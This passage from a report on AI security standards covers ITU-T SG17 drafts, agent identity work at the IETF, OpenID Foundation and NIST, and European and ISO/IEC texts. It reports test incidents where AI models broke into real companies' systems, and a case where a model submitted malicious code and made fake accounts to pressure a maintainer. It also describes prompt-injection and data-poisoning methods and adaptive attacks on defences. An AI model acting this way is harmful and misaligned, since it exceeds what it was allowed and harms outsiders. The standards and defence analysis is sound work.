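The group's first meeting was scheduled for 30 November and 1 December 2026 at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris, according to its ITU-T page. A week before, the page still showed "Coming soon" in place of a list of working groups. No public account of the results seems to have appeared by 5 December, so it is too early to say whether the group agreed on a definition or architecture. The next meeting is due in Geneva on 26 and 27 January 2027, during SG17's plenary.

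Constantin (2026) reports in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* that many organizations do not know how many agents they are running or what each is allowed to do. A plain inventory of agents and passwords would probably help them more in the next year than a reference architecture.

### Agent identity at the IETF, the OpenID Foundation and NIST

The other main efforts start from standards that companies already use. One is AIMS, a model described in a draft submitted to the IETF and explained in *Assembly Required*, from IDPro, a professional association for identity specialists. AIMS combines existing OAuth standards and adds to them only where they leave a gap. Like SG17's control plane, AIMS is a conceptual model, and companies can distribute its functions across several products.

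One gap it identifies is approval in the middle of a task. An existing standard, CIBA, can send a request to Ana's phone, but its sequence of messages does not fit an agent that has already started work and then needs permission to continue, which is what a "let-go button" would require. Another gap is the use of tokens for individual transactions between companies. The two approaches therefore cover some of the same problems, but the IETF draft breaks them into pieces small enough for a programmer to implement.

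In June 2026, SG17 asked the IETF to compare the two organizations' work, to consider X.dpidm-aAI as the starting point for a common "identity stack", and to propose ways to "align the leadership" of both organizations. The last request is ambitious because the two organizations have very different procedures. The IETF replied on 1 September, according to ITU's record.

The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. Its paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) finds that existing standards can handle simple agents inside one organization, but delegation across organizations needs more work. In ITU-T's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026), SG17 invited the foundation to join the focus group, with a deadline of 30 September. The ITU's record of that letter shows no reply.

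An existing connection between the two may be a better model for cooperation. ITU's meeting summary shows that in June 2026 SG17 determined two drafts based on the foundation's FAPI 2.0. FAPI 2.0 is a strict version of OAuth, originally for banking, that ties each token to a key held by its rightful user. If Ana's assistant forwarded such a token, the procurement agent could not use it without the assistant's key. SG17 can make a proven text of this kind an international standard without designing a competing one.

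In a 2026 concept paper on software and AI agent identity, NIST, the US standards institute, proposes a demonstration project to show how organizations could apply existing standards to agents. W3C, the consortium behind many web standards, has a community group on credentials that tie an agent to the organization that controls it. The group's work overlaps considerably with SG17's work on decentralized identity.

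The OAuth-based work is the more useful starting point for a company that needs to connect agents in early 2027, because much of the software already exists. SG17 would contribute most in areas that a token format does not cover, such as common terms and how responsibility is divided between companies and countries.

### Would verified identity have stopped the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents entered real outside systems during several security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into such systems. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*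 (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

In a separate case in July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

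The table lists steps from these incidents and judges what verified identity alone could have done about each.

| Step | Could it have blocked the step? | Could it have made the step traceable? |
|---|---|---|
| A test system has an unintended internet connection | No, this needs network isolation | No |
| An agent breaks into a company's system | Rarely, because a break-in usually avoids or defeats the login | Only if the testers' own system records the agent's outgoing traffic |
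| An agent uploads a malicious package to a public repository | Only if the repository rejects unverified publishers or agents | Yes, if the publisher has a verified identity |
| An agent makes fake accounts | Yes, if each account needs proof of a different real person | Yes, if the site links accounts to verified identities |
| An agent submits malicious code | No, because a verified contributor can also submit bad code | Yes, to the person or organization behind the account |

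Traceability would have helped somewhat in the break-ins. If the testers had given each agent an identity and recorded its traffic, they could have matched a victim's complaint to a particular test within minutes. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, which makes it more plausible that such records would have been complete.

A label for AI agents would not have been enough to catch the fake accounts, even though they are the clearest case for identity checks, because an agent that wants to pass as a human can leave out its credential. A website cannot then distinguish it from an ordinary visitor unless it asks everyone for proof of identity. Agent identity therefore works best for agents whose operators want them recognized, such as Ana's, and worst for those trying to deceive.

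The institute had permission to run its test, so a credential that named the institute and allowed "security testing" would have been genuine. To limit what the agent was authorized to do, the credential would also have needed a list of permitted targets, and an enforcement point would have had to block all others. Together, these could have stopped the break-ins, the package upload and the fake accounts, provided that the agent had no other way to reach the internet. A misconfigured connection, like the one in Anthropic's tests, could have bypassed the enforcement point.

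The institute's later experiments support putting such a limit outside the model. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. Evidently, a written instruction about who is off limits did not reliably control that model, whereas a blocked connection does not depend on the model following instructions.

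Requiring every account on an open-source project to prove a real identity would have made the pressure on the maintainer much harder to fake, but it would also turn away volunteers who use pseudonyms for good reasons, such as fear of their employer or government. Some decentralized identity systems can prove that an account belongs to a unique person without revealing that person's name. These systems would let those volunteers stay but make it harder to find out who was behind a malicious contribution.

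## Who else writes AI security standards, and how do they fit together?

At least seven other bodies publish AI security texts, and most cover the same attacks. The texts differ mainly in who they are written for and whether they give advice or set requirements. SG17's broadest AI draft, X.2211, explicitly builds on two ISO/IEC standards, but its closest competitor is a European text in force since December 2025.

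| Body | Main text | Kind of text | Intended users | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | 27090, security threats to AI | Guidance | Organizations that develop or use AI | Published 14 October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC | 27091, privacy in AI | Guidance | Organizations that develop or use AI | Final draft since July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC | 42001, AI management | Requirements for an organization's processes | Organizations that provide or use AI | In force since December 2023 |
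| ETSI | EN 304 223, baseline security | Requirements | Developers, operators and holders of data | In force since December 2025 |
| CEN-CENELEC | prEN 18282, cybersecurity of AI | Requirements and tests | Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU | Draft, in public enquiry from May 2026 |
| NIST | Cyber AI Profile | Priorities for managing risk | Organizations that use NIST's cybersecurity framework | Preliminary draft of December 2025 |
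| NIST | Control overlays for AI | Selected and adapted controls | Organizations that use NIST's control catalogue | Outline of January 2026 |
| 3GPP | TS 33.501, 5G security | Detailed technical requirements | Makers and operators of mobile networks | In force, revised with each release |
| OWASP | AI Exchange | Open catalogue of threats and controls | Developers and testers | Continuously updated |
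| MITRE | ATLAS | Open catalogue of attack techniques | Security teams | Continuously updated |

### ISO/IEC: threats, privacy and management

The international standards organizations ISO and IEC write their information technology standards through a joint committee. Its subcommittee SC 27 handles security, and SC 42 handles AI.

SC 27 began work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022. The standard, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), is meant to help organizations understand the consequences of AI-specific threats and to describe how to detect and mitigate them. It offers guidance and sets no requirements for companies to meet.

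According to IsecT's description of ISO/IEC 27090 on ISO27001security, the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. It devotes about a page to each, typically describing the attack, its possible effects on the organization, and ways to detect and mitigate it. One annex matches attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets at risk. Another deals with federated machine learning, which is also the subject of SG17's draft X.2212.

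ISO27001security criticizes 27090 for focusing on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely ignoring accidents and insiders. If an employee of the mobile operator uploaded last year's prices to the assistant's knowledge base by mistake, 27090 probably wouldn't cover it. The narrow scope does have the advantage of keeping attacks separate from problems such as bias, whereas SG17's 2022 report listed them together.

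The privacy standard, 27091, is a little behind. ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity and Privacy — Artificial Intelligence — Privacy protection* (2026) shows that the final draft entered the formal approval stage on 13 July. The standard gives guidance on finding privacy risks throughout a system's life, evaluating their consequences and treating them. For the mobile operator, the obvious risk is that the assistant repeats details from one subscriber's conversation to another subscriber.

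ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, such as assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and carrying out internal audits. An outside auditor can certify that an organization meets these requirements, but the certificate covers the management system, not a particular model. The operator could have excellent procedures and still run an assistant that follows a reseller's hidden instructions.

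### ETSI and CEN-CENELEC: two European texts

ETSI is the European standards body for telecommunications, although companies from outside Europe can join. It first published its baseline for AI security in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. After a public enquiry and a vote, the text became a European Standard, EN 304 223.

That standard (ETSI, 2025) sets out 13 principles and 72 numbered provisions in 16 pages. The principles cover five phases, from design to the end of a system's life. Provisions with "shall" are requirements, and those with "should" are recommendations. Most of the principles name the groups primarily responsible. A company that adapts a model and then runs it counts as both a developer and a system operator, so the mobile operator would have both sets of duties.

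Several provisions apply directly to the assistant:

- The operator must limit the assistant's permissions on other systems, such as billing, to those it needs, and must assess the risks of granting them.
- It must test the assistant before deployment.
- It must log system and user actions.
- When it retires the assistant, it must securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

These duties apply to running and retiring a system, for which the 2024 version of X.2211 had mostly recommendations or nothing. But ETSI's provisions are short. A separate guide, TR 104 128, gives examples of how to implement them, and TS 104 216 covers how to assess conformity.

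CEN and CENELEC, Europe's other two official standards bodies, are writing a more specialized text through their joint AI committee, JTC 21. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft of prEN 18282, applies to systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and supports the Act's article on cybersecurity. It excludes conventional cybersecurity, so it would not deal with a weak password on an administration page.

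The draft groups the main threats under data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. For each group, it has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. Generative AI threats get only a single clause of about a page, without those five subdivisions, even though most of the assistants and agents that companies now deploy use generative models.

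The enquiry in Germany closed on 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from DIN, the German standards institute. DIN sells the draft for €149.80 or more, while ETSI's standard is free to download.

Some organizations will have reason to use both. A bank whose loan model counts as high-risk could use EN 304 223 for staff training, inventories and vulnerability reporting, and prEN 18282 for testing against particular attacks.

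### NIST: a profile and a set of overlays

NIST is adapting two of its established products to AI. The first is its Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into securing AI components, using AI for defence and stopping AI-enabled attacks. Three of SG17's four dimensions of AI security match these almost exactly. The December 2025 draft is still the only version in NIST's document history, although NIST intended the next version to be final.

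The second product is more detailed. NIST has a catalogue of over a thousand security controls, SP 800-53, and an *overlay* is a selection from it, adapted to one kind of system. In its January outline, NIST (2026) describes how it builds an overlay:

1. It takes the attacks in its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and finds the controls in the catalogue that address each one.
2. It identifies the controls that an organization should already have, on the assumption that it applies NIST's "moderate" baseline to its ordinary systems.
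3. It tailors the selected controls to a particular use of AI.

For example, the overlay extends "least privilege", an ordinary control for staff accounts, to models and training pipelines, which should also have only the access rights they need. The method suits an organization that already works with SP 800-53, but a small company without the moderate baseline would have to start with several hundred general controls.

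NIST plans one volume on method and four on types of use, starting with predictive AI, followed by generative AI and AI developers, and ending with agents. It intended to release the first drafts by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. As of the 20 October update to the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), NIST had not announced any of these drafts there.

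That update did change the project's name. An executive order of 29 September requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". This will confuse readers of SP 800-53, where "SI" is already the code for System and Information Integrity. Control SI-10, for instance, is a check on input to any computer system. Anyone comparing NIST's new texts with those of other bodies will also have to remember that "SI systems" means AI systems.

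### 3GPP, OWASP and MITRE

3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies that includes ETSI, writes the specifications for mobile networks. A 5G network can contain an analytics function that trains models, for example to predict which cells will be busy. 3GPP's TS 33.501 sets rules for how network functions share these models and which functions may take part in federated training. To obtain a model, a function needs an access token based on OAuth, the standard that Ana's assistant used to reach her firm's purchasing account.

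These rules are precise enough for two manufacturers' equipment to work together. Few of the other texts are written for that purpose. But the rules cover only the network's own functions, so they would not apply to the operator's customer-service assistant. They also control who receives a model rather than how it behaves. 3GPP is now studying security for 6G, including AI.

OWASP and MITRE publish catalogues rather than formal standards. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, runs the AI Exchange, where each control has a name and a permanent link. Contributors can change the catalogue whenever they agree on an edit, so it covers new designs quickly. For example, OWASP's *Development-time threats* covers tampering with the stored plans of AI agents. It recommends protecting the plans against changes, checking each new plan against the organization's policy before the agent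 carries it out, and logging the agent's planning decisions.

MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue that describes attacks from the attacker's side. Each technique has a number, such as AML.T0020 for poisoning training data, and is linked to known cases and possible mitigations. NIST's taxonomy uses similar codes, such as AML.011, but the two systems are unrelated, so a security report should name the catalogue as well as the code.

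### Four texts applied to data poisoning

Suppose the mobile operator retrains its assistant every month on conversations that subscribers rated helpful. A reseller persuades 300 real subscribers to give top ratings to conversations in which the assistant recommended its premium tariff. After the next retraining, the assistant recommends that tariff more often.

| Text | What it offers against this attack | Force within the text | What the operator still has to decide |
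|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Advice on detecting and mitigating poisoning, in about a page | Guidance | Whether to follow the advice |
| EN 304 223 | Checks on the data, repeated after changes based on feedback, and analysis of logs | Checks required, log analysis recommended | Which checks to run and how strict to make them |
| prEN 18282 | Measures under five headings, a test of resistance to poisoning, and acceptance criteria | Requirements, with justified alternatives allowed | Which measures suit the system |
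| NIST overlay outline | Candidate controls on the origin, integrity and sources of data | Proposed controls | Which controls to apply, and any values that NIST leaves open |

ETSI's wording fits the attack well. Organizations must check and clean their data, and do so again when they revise a model "in response to user feedback or continuous learning", so the operator cannot rely on a check it made before launching the assistant.

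Whether the operator notices the false ratings depends on which check it chooses. If the month's 20,000 ratings include the reseller's 300 false ones, those make up 1.5% of the total, and a check of the whole set might miss them. If only 800 of the ratings concern tariffs, the false ones make up 37.5% of that group and are much easier to notice. Either check would satisfy the provision.

Another provision in EN 304 223 requires controls against attacks through a developer's programming interface and suggests limiting the rate of access, partly to slow poisoning. A limit of one rating per subscriber per day would not help here, because each of the 300 subscribers needs to submit only one.

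ETSI also requires developers to document where they obtained public training data. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time. ETSI reasons that developers are likely to discover poisoning only after training, "if at all". If a website is found to have contained poisoned text in March, the developer can check whether it copied the page that month. The provision would help the company that built the operator's model more than the operator, since subscribers' ratings are not public data. The operator would have to rely on a weaker provision, which recommends documenting the sources of human feedback.

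NIST's candidate controls include one that restricts input to trusted sources and approved formats. The operator might reasonably consider its own logged-in subscribers a trusted source, so the false ratings would pass. One of NIST's two planned examples is a recruitment system that reads applicants' résumés and updates its model after interviews and hires. It has a similar weakness because an employer cannot restrict applications to people it already trusts.

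The European draft seems to be the most detailed. It has more than two pages on measures against data poisoning and a separate clause on testing for resistance. Its stated aim is to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough. But the public sample stops before the measures, so only buyers can check whether the criteria include numbers, such as the share of false ratings a model should withstand.

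All four texts cover detection as well as prevention, and none assumes that an organization can keep all bad data out. They agree partly because they draw on the same sources. EN 304 223 cites OWASP's AI Exchange under 10 of its 13 principles and MITRE's mitigations under five, and it also cites an earlier edition of the taxonomy behind NIST's overlays. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if four groups had reached the same conclusions independently.

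### Where the texts conflict

The most practical conflict is over what counts as data poisoning. ETSI limits the term to malicious data in training datasets. CEN-CENELEC's draft also includes data that a system uses while it is running or retrieves from a document store. The draft takes its definition from an earlier version of ISO/IEC 27090 and doesn't list retrieval among its changes, so that part probably comes from ISO/IEC.

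The help article with hidden instructions is not data poisoning under ETSI's definition, because nobody trains the model on it, but under the CEN-CENELEC definition it is both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. A supplier could therefore test only its training data and truthfully claim protection against data poisoning under EN 304 223, while a customer who knew the other definition would assume the claim covered the document store. The two parties should specify in their contract which definition applies.

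A smaller problem is that the standards use the word "control" differently. In NIST's catalogue and most security standards, it means any measure that reduces a risk, while in prEN 18282 it means a measure that limits the consequences of an attack rather than preventing or detecting it. A password requirement is a control in the usual sense but would come under "prevent" in the European draft.

The texts also use different criteria for acceptable risk. ETSI lets system operators consider cost and "their corporate risk tolerance" when choosing controls. The CEN-CENELEC draft calls for a level of security appropriate to the system's purpose and circumstances, and mentions possible harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. If poisoning made a bank's loan model wrongly reject some applicants, the bank might tolerate losing a few customers, but the rejected applicants would not have agreed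 to that risk. An organization that has to meet both texts would need to apply the stricter criteria.

Cross-references can also introduce errors. A note in prEN 18282 equates data poisoning with "data manipulation" in ISO/IEC 19761. That standard is a method for measuring software size, and the definition the draft quotes describes ordinary data processing, with no attacker involved. Catching such errors is part of the enquiry's purpose.

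### How standards bodies try to avoid duplication

Standards groups most often coordinate through *liaison statements*, which are formal letters between groups. ITU reports that SG17 received 55 at its June 2026 meeting and sent about 27. They take little effort and give other groups a chance to object early, but the recipient does not have to act on them or even reply.

*Common text* is much stronger, because ITU-T and ISO/IEC publish the same wording and neither can change it alone. Agreeing on each change takes time, but a product maker has only one set of requirements to follow. SG17 uses this method for the X.509 family, and its experts planned to meet their ISO/IEC counterparts in Takamatsu, Japan, from 30 November to 4 December 2026 to continue that work.

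A *normative reference* makes part of another standard compulsory. If a text on AI services normatively cited EN 304 223, a company would have to meet the cited provisions to comply with that text. The citation would avoid the work of drafting those provisions again, but the text would then depend on a document that another body can revise. Standards often cite a dated edition for this reason. ITU-T Recommendation A.5 covers how to include references to other organizations' documents.

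An *informative reference* only points to useful reading. EN 304 223 and prEN 18282 contain no normative references, so a company can apply either one without buying a second standard. But each has to include its own version of requirements that other standards already contain.

*Adoption* means taking over another body's finished text. CEN and CENELEC are adopting ISO/IEC 42001. Their catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* (2025), shows that the enquiry began in November 2025 and that publication is planned for January 2028, more than four years after the original. Within Europe, adoption also removes duplicates. The draft timetable in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026) sets a deadline for countries to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Slovenia published its version in January 2026.

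Much coordination also happens through people who sit on several committees. Rob van der Veer, of the Dutch company Software Improvement Group, spoke at SG17's February 2024 workshop. *Developments at ISO/IEC, CEN/CENELEC and OWASP* (van der Veer, 2024) lists work on 27090, 27091, OWASP's AI Exchange and the European group drafting prEN 18282. Someone in that position can spot a conflict months before a liaison letter arrives. But this depends on a few experts and their employers, and it leaves little public record of why a committee chose one wording over another.

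### FAPI 2.0, STIX and TAXII

In June 2026, SG17 moved two texts based on the OpenID Foundation's FAPI 2.0 towards approval and dropped X.stie and X.taeii, the two drafts named after the OASIS formats STIX and TAXII.

FAPI 2.0, the strict version of OAuth, has two main parts. The attacker model, which SG17 determined as X.2311, defines what an attacker can do, such as read certain messages or run a malicious website. The security profile, X.2312, sets the rules software must follow to resist such an attacker. Because the model's assumptions are exact, researchers at the University of Stuttgart could analyse the protocol mathematically before the OpenID Foundation finalized it in February 2025.

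SG17 thus received a text that experts had already examined and companies had built into products. The foundation also runs conformance tests for it. An ITU edition adds international status, which may help a regulator whose rules favour standards from official bodies. But the two editions could come to differ. If the foundation corrects a flaw and SG17 takes another year to approve the correction, a bank that follows the ITU edition will lack the fix until then. SG17 can reduce this risk by making few changes and naming the exact version it adopted. Governments still have to decide on both drafts.

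The titles of the two dropped drafts are the full names of OASIS's STIX and TAXII, with only the abbreviations changed. STIX is a format for describing threats, such as a malicious web address and the criminal group that uses it. TAXII is a protocol for sending those descriptions between organizations.

Suppose a bank discovers a website that imitates its login page. It can record the site's address in STIX and send the record through TAXII to other banks, whose security software can then block the site automatically. This works only if every program uses the same names for the same facts. A STIX record of this kind has a "valid_from" field, which gives the date from which the information applies. If an ITU version had called this field "start_date", software written for STIX would not have recognized it.

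ITU gives no reason for discontinuing the drafts, and no public explanation seems to have appeared elsewhere. SG17 is still interested in threat information, since it opened a draft on collecting malicious web addresses at the same June meeting. It also does not object to OASIS standards in principle, having adopted SAML, an OASIS format for exchanging login information, as X.1141 in 2006. The more likely explanations are that the drafts lacked active editors, that SG17 and OASIS had not agreed on who would maintain the text, or that members saw little use for a second edition of formats that anyone can already download. The public record does not favour any one of these.

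Dropping the drafts probably did users little harm, since they can still use the OASIS versions. Suppliers also don't have to support two sets of names. FAPI 2.0 was a better candidate for adoption, as long as SG17 keeps its technical content intact.

### Does X.2211 complement ISO/IEC 27090 or duplicate it?

SG17's main AI security draft, X.2211, has no ISO/IEC equivalent. According to ITU, it offers detailed requirements "in addition to the high-level mitigations" in ISO/IEC 27090, and it uses the AI system model from ISO/IEC 27091, which identifies the parts of an AI system and the connections between them. Terms such as "training data" and "deployed model" should therefore refer to the same parts in X.2211 and 27091.

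In principle, ISO/IEC 27090 and the ITU draft X.2211 complement each other well. ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance arranged mainly by attack, while X.2211 sets requirements arranged by life-cycle stage. A data engineer could look up what to do before training under one stage in X.2211 instead of reading about a dozen attacks. An organization could also claim conformity with X.2211, which it cannot do with guidance such as ISO/IEC 27090.

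That division of labour depends on X.2211 being more detailed than a page of advice. The 2024 version's circular requirement on abnormal data was less detailed than a useful page on detecting poisoning would be. SG17 has had two years to improve the requirement, but the public summary does not show whether it did.

SG17 determined X.2211 in June 2026, four months before ISO/IEC published 27090 and while 27091 was still a draft. The summary marks both references with a "b", which the ITU usually uses for bibliography entries, so they appear to be informative. A late change to either standard would not invalidate X.2211, but it could leave the draft with an outdated term or model. SG17 can still amend the text before governments decide, and should at least check it against the published 27090.

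X.2211 overlaps more with EN 304 223. Both set general requirements throughout an AI system's life, for many of the same organizations. ETSI's requirement to check and clean data against poisoning is close to the 2024 draft's requirement to find abnormal data and prepare countermeasures.

The overlap did not come from deliberate copying. SG17 registered X.2211 in September 2023, and ETSI first published its baseline in April 2025. The two bodies had a channel for coordination, since ITU lists ETSI among the draft's liaison partners. But the entry still names ISG-SAI, an industry group that ETSI has since replaced with the technical committee responsible for EN 304 223. The public summary of X.2211 does not mention EN 304 223, and the ETSI standard lists no ITU texts in its references.

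X.2211 therefore complements ISO/IEC 27090 in form but, on the public evidence, largely duplicates EN 304 223. This duplication would create extra work for companies that have to comply with both. A supplier that sells the same assistant in Korea and Germany might have to present the same data checks to two assessors, using different clause numbers and stage names for each.

SG17 could remove much of that burden with a table that matches each requirement in X.2211 to the corresponding ETSI provision and ISO/IEC threat, and shows which requirements are new. If most of the requirements in X.2211 had an ETSI equivalent, SG17 would do better to adopt EN 304 223, as it is doing with FAPI 2.0, and keep only the requirements that EN 304 223 lacks. Until the full text of X.2211 is public, an organization that needs general AI security requirements should start with EN 304 223 and use ISO/IEC 27090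 to understand the attacks those requirements are meant to prevent.

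## Which AI security problems still lack a usable or testable requirement?

SG17's work on AI security has three kinds of gaps, and each needs a different remedy. Some subjects, such as warning other organizations about an AI incident, have no finished SG17 text. Others have a text but no test of whether a system meets it. Prompt injection is a harder case because no known technique would reliably meet a requirement to prevent it.

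### Clauses with and without a test

A requirement is testable if two competent assessors who examine the same system would reach the same verdict. One SG17 draft, X.LLMCC, contains some clauses that meet this standard and others that do not. It covers *confidential computing*, in which a server's processor keeps data encrypted in memory and isolated while working on it, so that even the server's owner cannot read it. Suppose the mobile operator wants to run its customer-service assistant this way on a rented server:

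1. The operator lists the software versions and settings it will accept.
2. The processor creates a protected area and signs a report on the software running there.
3. The operator checks the report against its list, a step called *remote attestation*.
4. If the report matches, the operator releases the key that decrypts the model.

The early version in ITU-T's *Output* (2025), which SG17 sent to the IETF, calls for this sequence. An assessor can test it by offering a server with outdated software and checking that the operator's system withholds the key.

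The clause on attacks against the model itself is much weaker. It recommends evaluating robustness and data leakage with "tests appropriate to the intended use and risk profile" but names no tests. A supplier could follow this advice by sending the model ten hostile messages or a million. The editors still have time to improve the clause, since ITU-T's *Guidelines for large language model data security based on confidential computing* (2025) gives December 2027 as the target date.

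A usable test of this kind would need a *pass mark*, the highest share of attacks that may succeed. It would also need an *attack budget*, which sets the number of attempts and the tester's knowledge and computing power. Finally, it would need a *repeatable procedure*, including the exact model version and a rule for what counts as a successful attack.

The number of attempts matters because a short test can miss a weakness that a persistent attacker would find. If an assessor tries 100 hidden instructions on the assistant and each has a 1% chance of success, all 100 will still fail about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). An attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The assessor would need about 300 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate was below 1%. Even that calculation assumes that attempts are independent, while real attackers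 learn from their failures.

### SG17's evaluation texts

SG17 finished its first report on testing AI security, XSTR.se-AI, in December 2025. According to ITU's public outline, the report divides evaluation into three dimensions (data, model and environment) and provides indicators for each. The outline does not list the indicators. For the operator's assistant, they might include the share of false ratings in the training data, the share of hidden instructions that the model follows, and the number of uncorrected flaws on the servers. The outline describes evaluation methods more cautiously, as something the report "tries to give".

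A draft Recommendation, X.seg-AI, uses the same framework. Its summary in ITU-T's *Security evaluation guidelines for Artificial Intelligence technology in ICT* (2026) is almost identical to the outline of the report, except that the draft "provides" the methods. According to the summary, there is no unified standard for AI security evaluation, so evaluations may lack objectivity. China Mobile, Alibaba and the research academy CAICT support the draft, which SG17 plans to finish in the first quarter of 2028.

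XSTR.AI-GSB, which CAICT and China Mobile proposed in ITU-T's *Proposal on draft new work item Technical Report XSTR.AI-GSB* (2025), contains guidelines for security benchmarks of foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many uses. Benchmarks are standard sets of test tasks that make models easy to compare, but a developer can train a model on the known tasks, and a high score may then reflect only that training.

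The fourth text, ITU-T's *Security evaluation methods for Artificial Intelligence agent* (XSTR.sem-AIA, 2025), describes indicators and recommended tests for four capabilities of AI agents: perception and cognition, planning, memory, and action. Testing these separately could help show which safeguards work. For example, a perception test might check whether the assistant follows an instruction hidden in a help article, and an action test might check whether the resulting command reaches the billing system. If the assistant failed the first test but passed the second, the operator would learn that its confirmation screen works.

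SG17 told the IETF in ITU-T's *LS on SG17 new work item XSTR.sem-AIA* (2026) that it wants the report to help companies that provide agents. These companies could use it to find weaknesses early. A customer comparing two suppliers would need stricter rules, because otherwise each supplier could choose an easier version of the same test.

None of the public descriptions of the four texts mentions a pass mark or an attack budget. XSTR.sem-AIA could provide a repeatable procedure if it specifies its recommended tests in enough detail, but its target date is December 2027. Three of the four texts are technical reports, so any pass mark in them would only be a suggestion. Only X.seg-AI could set a normative threshold, but its title indicates that it will contain guidelines.

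A single pass mark probably would not suit every system, because an assistant that answers questions from public help pages can tolerate more successful attacks than one that moves money. SG17 could instead standardize the attack budget and procedure, and leave the threshold to buyers or regulators. Car makers similarly measure fuel consumption on a standard driving cycle, which makes the figures comparable, and governments decide separately which figures are acceptable.

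ITU-T's Study Group 21, which covers multimedia, is working on the same problem. Its benchmark Recommendation, *Assessment criteria for foundation models*, was approved in March 2025. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* reports that a second assessment framework followed in December and includes security. The group is also developing a benchmark for agents, described in ITU-T's *Assessment criteria for artificial intelligence agents*. This benchmark aims for reproducible and comparable results, but it measures general capabilities and task performance.

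China Mobile supports work on agent evaluation in both ITU study groups and has also taken the subject to the IETF. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Chen, Yu and Lin, 2026) proposes 55 metrics for risks in perception, memory, decision-making and execution. These areas closely match the four capabilities in XSTR.sem-AIA. The document is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit, and has no formal standing as a standard. If it and XSTR.sem-AIA use different metrics for the same risks, an agent could do well under one and poorly under the other.

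### How well do defences against prompt injection work?

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. The researchers used automated attackers that adapted to each defence, and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

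Test results for two defences depended heavily on the attacks used. One defence marks trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. Attacks from a fixed, known set succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An automated attacker that could adapt succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences, and human participants also broke both many times.

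These figures do not mean that 90% of attacks on an ordinary chatbot succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. They also tested each defence on its own, while a careful operator would combine several.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the effort involved. The researchers gave a chatbot three secrets and had an AI-driven attacker try to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and learned from the results. The researchers tested nine configurations, including one with no defence, in more than 20,000 attacks.

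Five of the configurations used a single defence other than an output filter. All five prevented a severe leak, typically of all three secrets at once, for the first 25 rounds, then failed within 277 rounds. The table shows how many would have passed a test with a given attack budget, based on the round in which each one failed.

| Attack budget | Defences that would pass, out of five |
|---|---|
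| 250 attempts | 5 |
| 500 attempts | 3 |
| 1,000 attempts | 2 |
| 2,500 attempts | 1 |
| 3,000 attempts | 0 |

A standard that required "no severe leaks" without specifying how many attacks to try would allow a supplier to stop at 250 attempts and advertise a perfect score. The exact numbers could easily change in another run. Leaks were also typically minor until one attack suddenly succeeded, so a tester would see no gradual decline as a warning.

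The most successful defence was a filter outside the model that compared each answer with the chatbot's confidential instructions and blocked any match. Deep and colleagues found no leaks in six runs with this filter, used alone or with other defences. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

This result is less conclusive than it looks. Much like the filter, the scoring system checked for exact matches with the secrets, so a secret leaked in an altered form could have passed the filter and been scored as no leak. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences. The main tests also used only one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters switched off, and newer models may withstand attacks for longer.

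The study found that defences inside the model also helped. When the team removed the output filter but kept all the other defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. None scored above 0.10 on a scale where each complete secret counted for 0.30, so no attack obtained a complete secret. Layers of imperfect defences can evidently make an attack much harder, even if nobody can guarantee that they will hold.

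### What could "shall resist prompt injection" mean?

If no technique gives immunity, a supplier, a customer and an assessor could each understand a clause such as "the system shall resist prompt injection" differently. The table compares four versions of the clause that are more precise, written for the operator's assistant.

| Possible requirement | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
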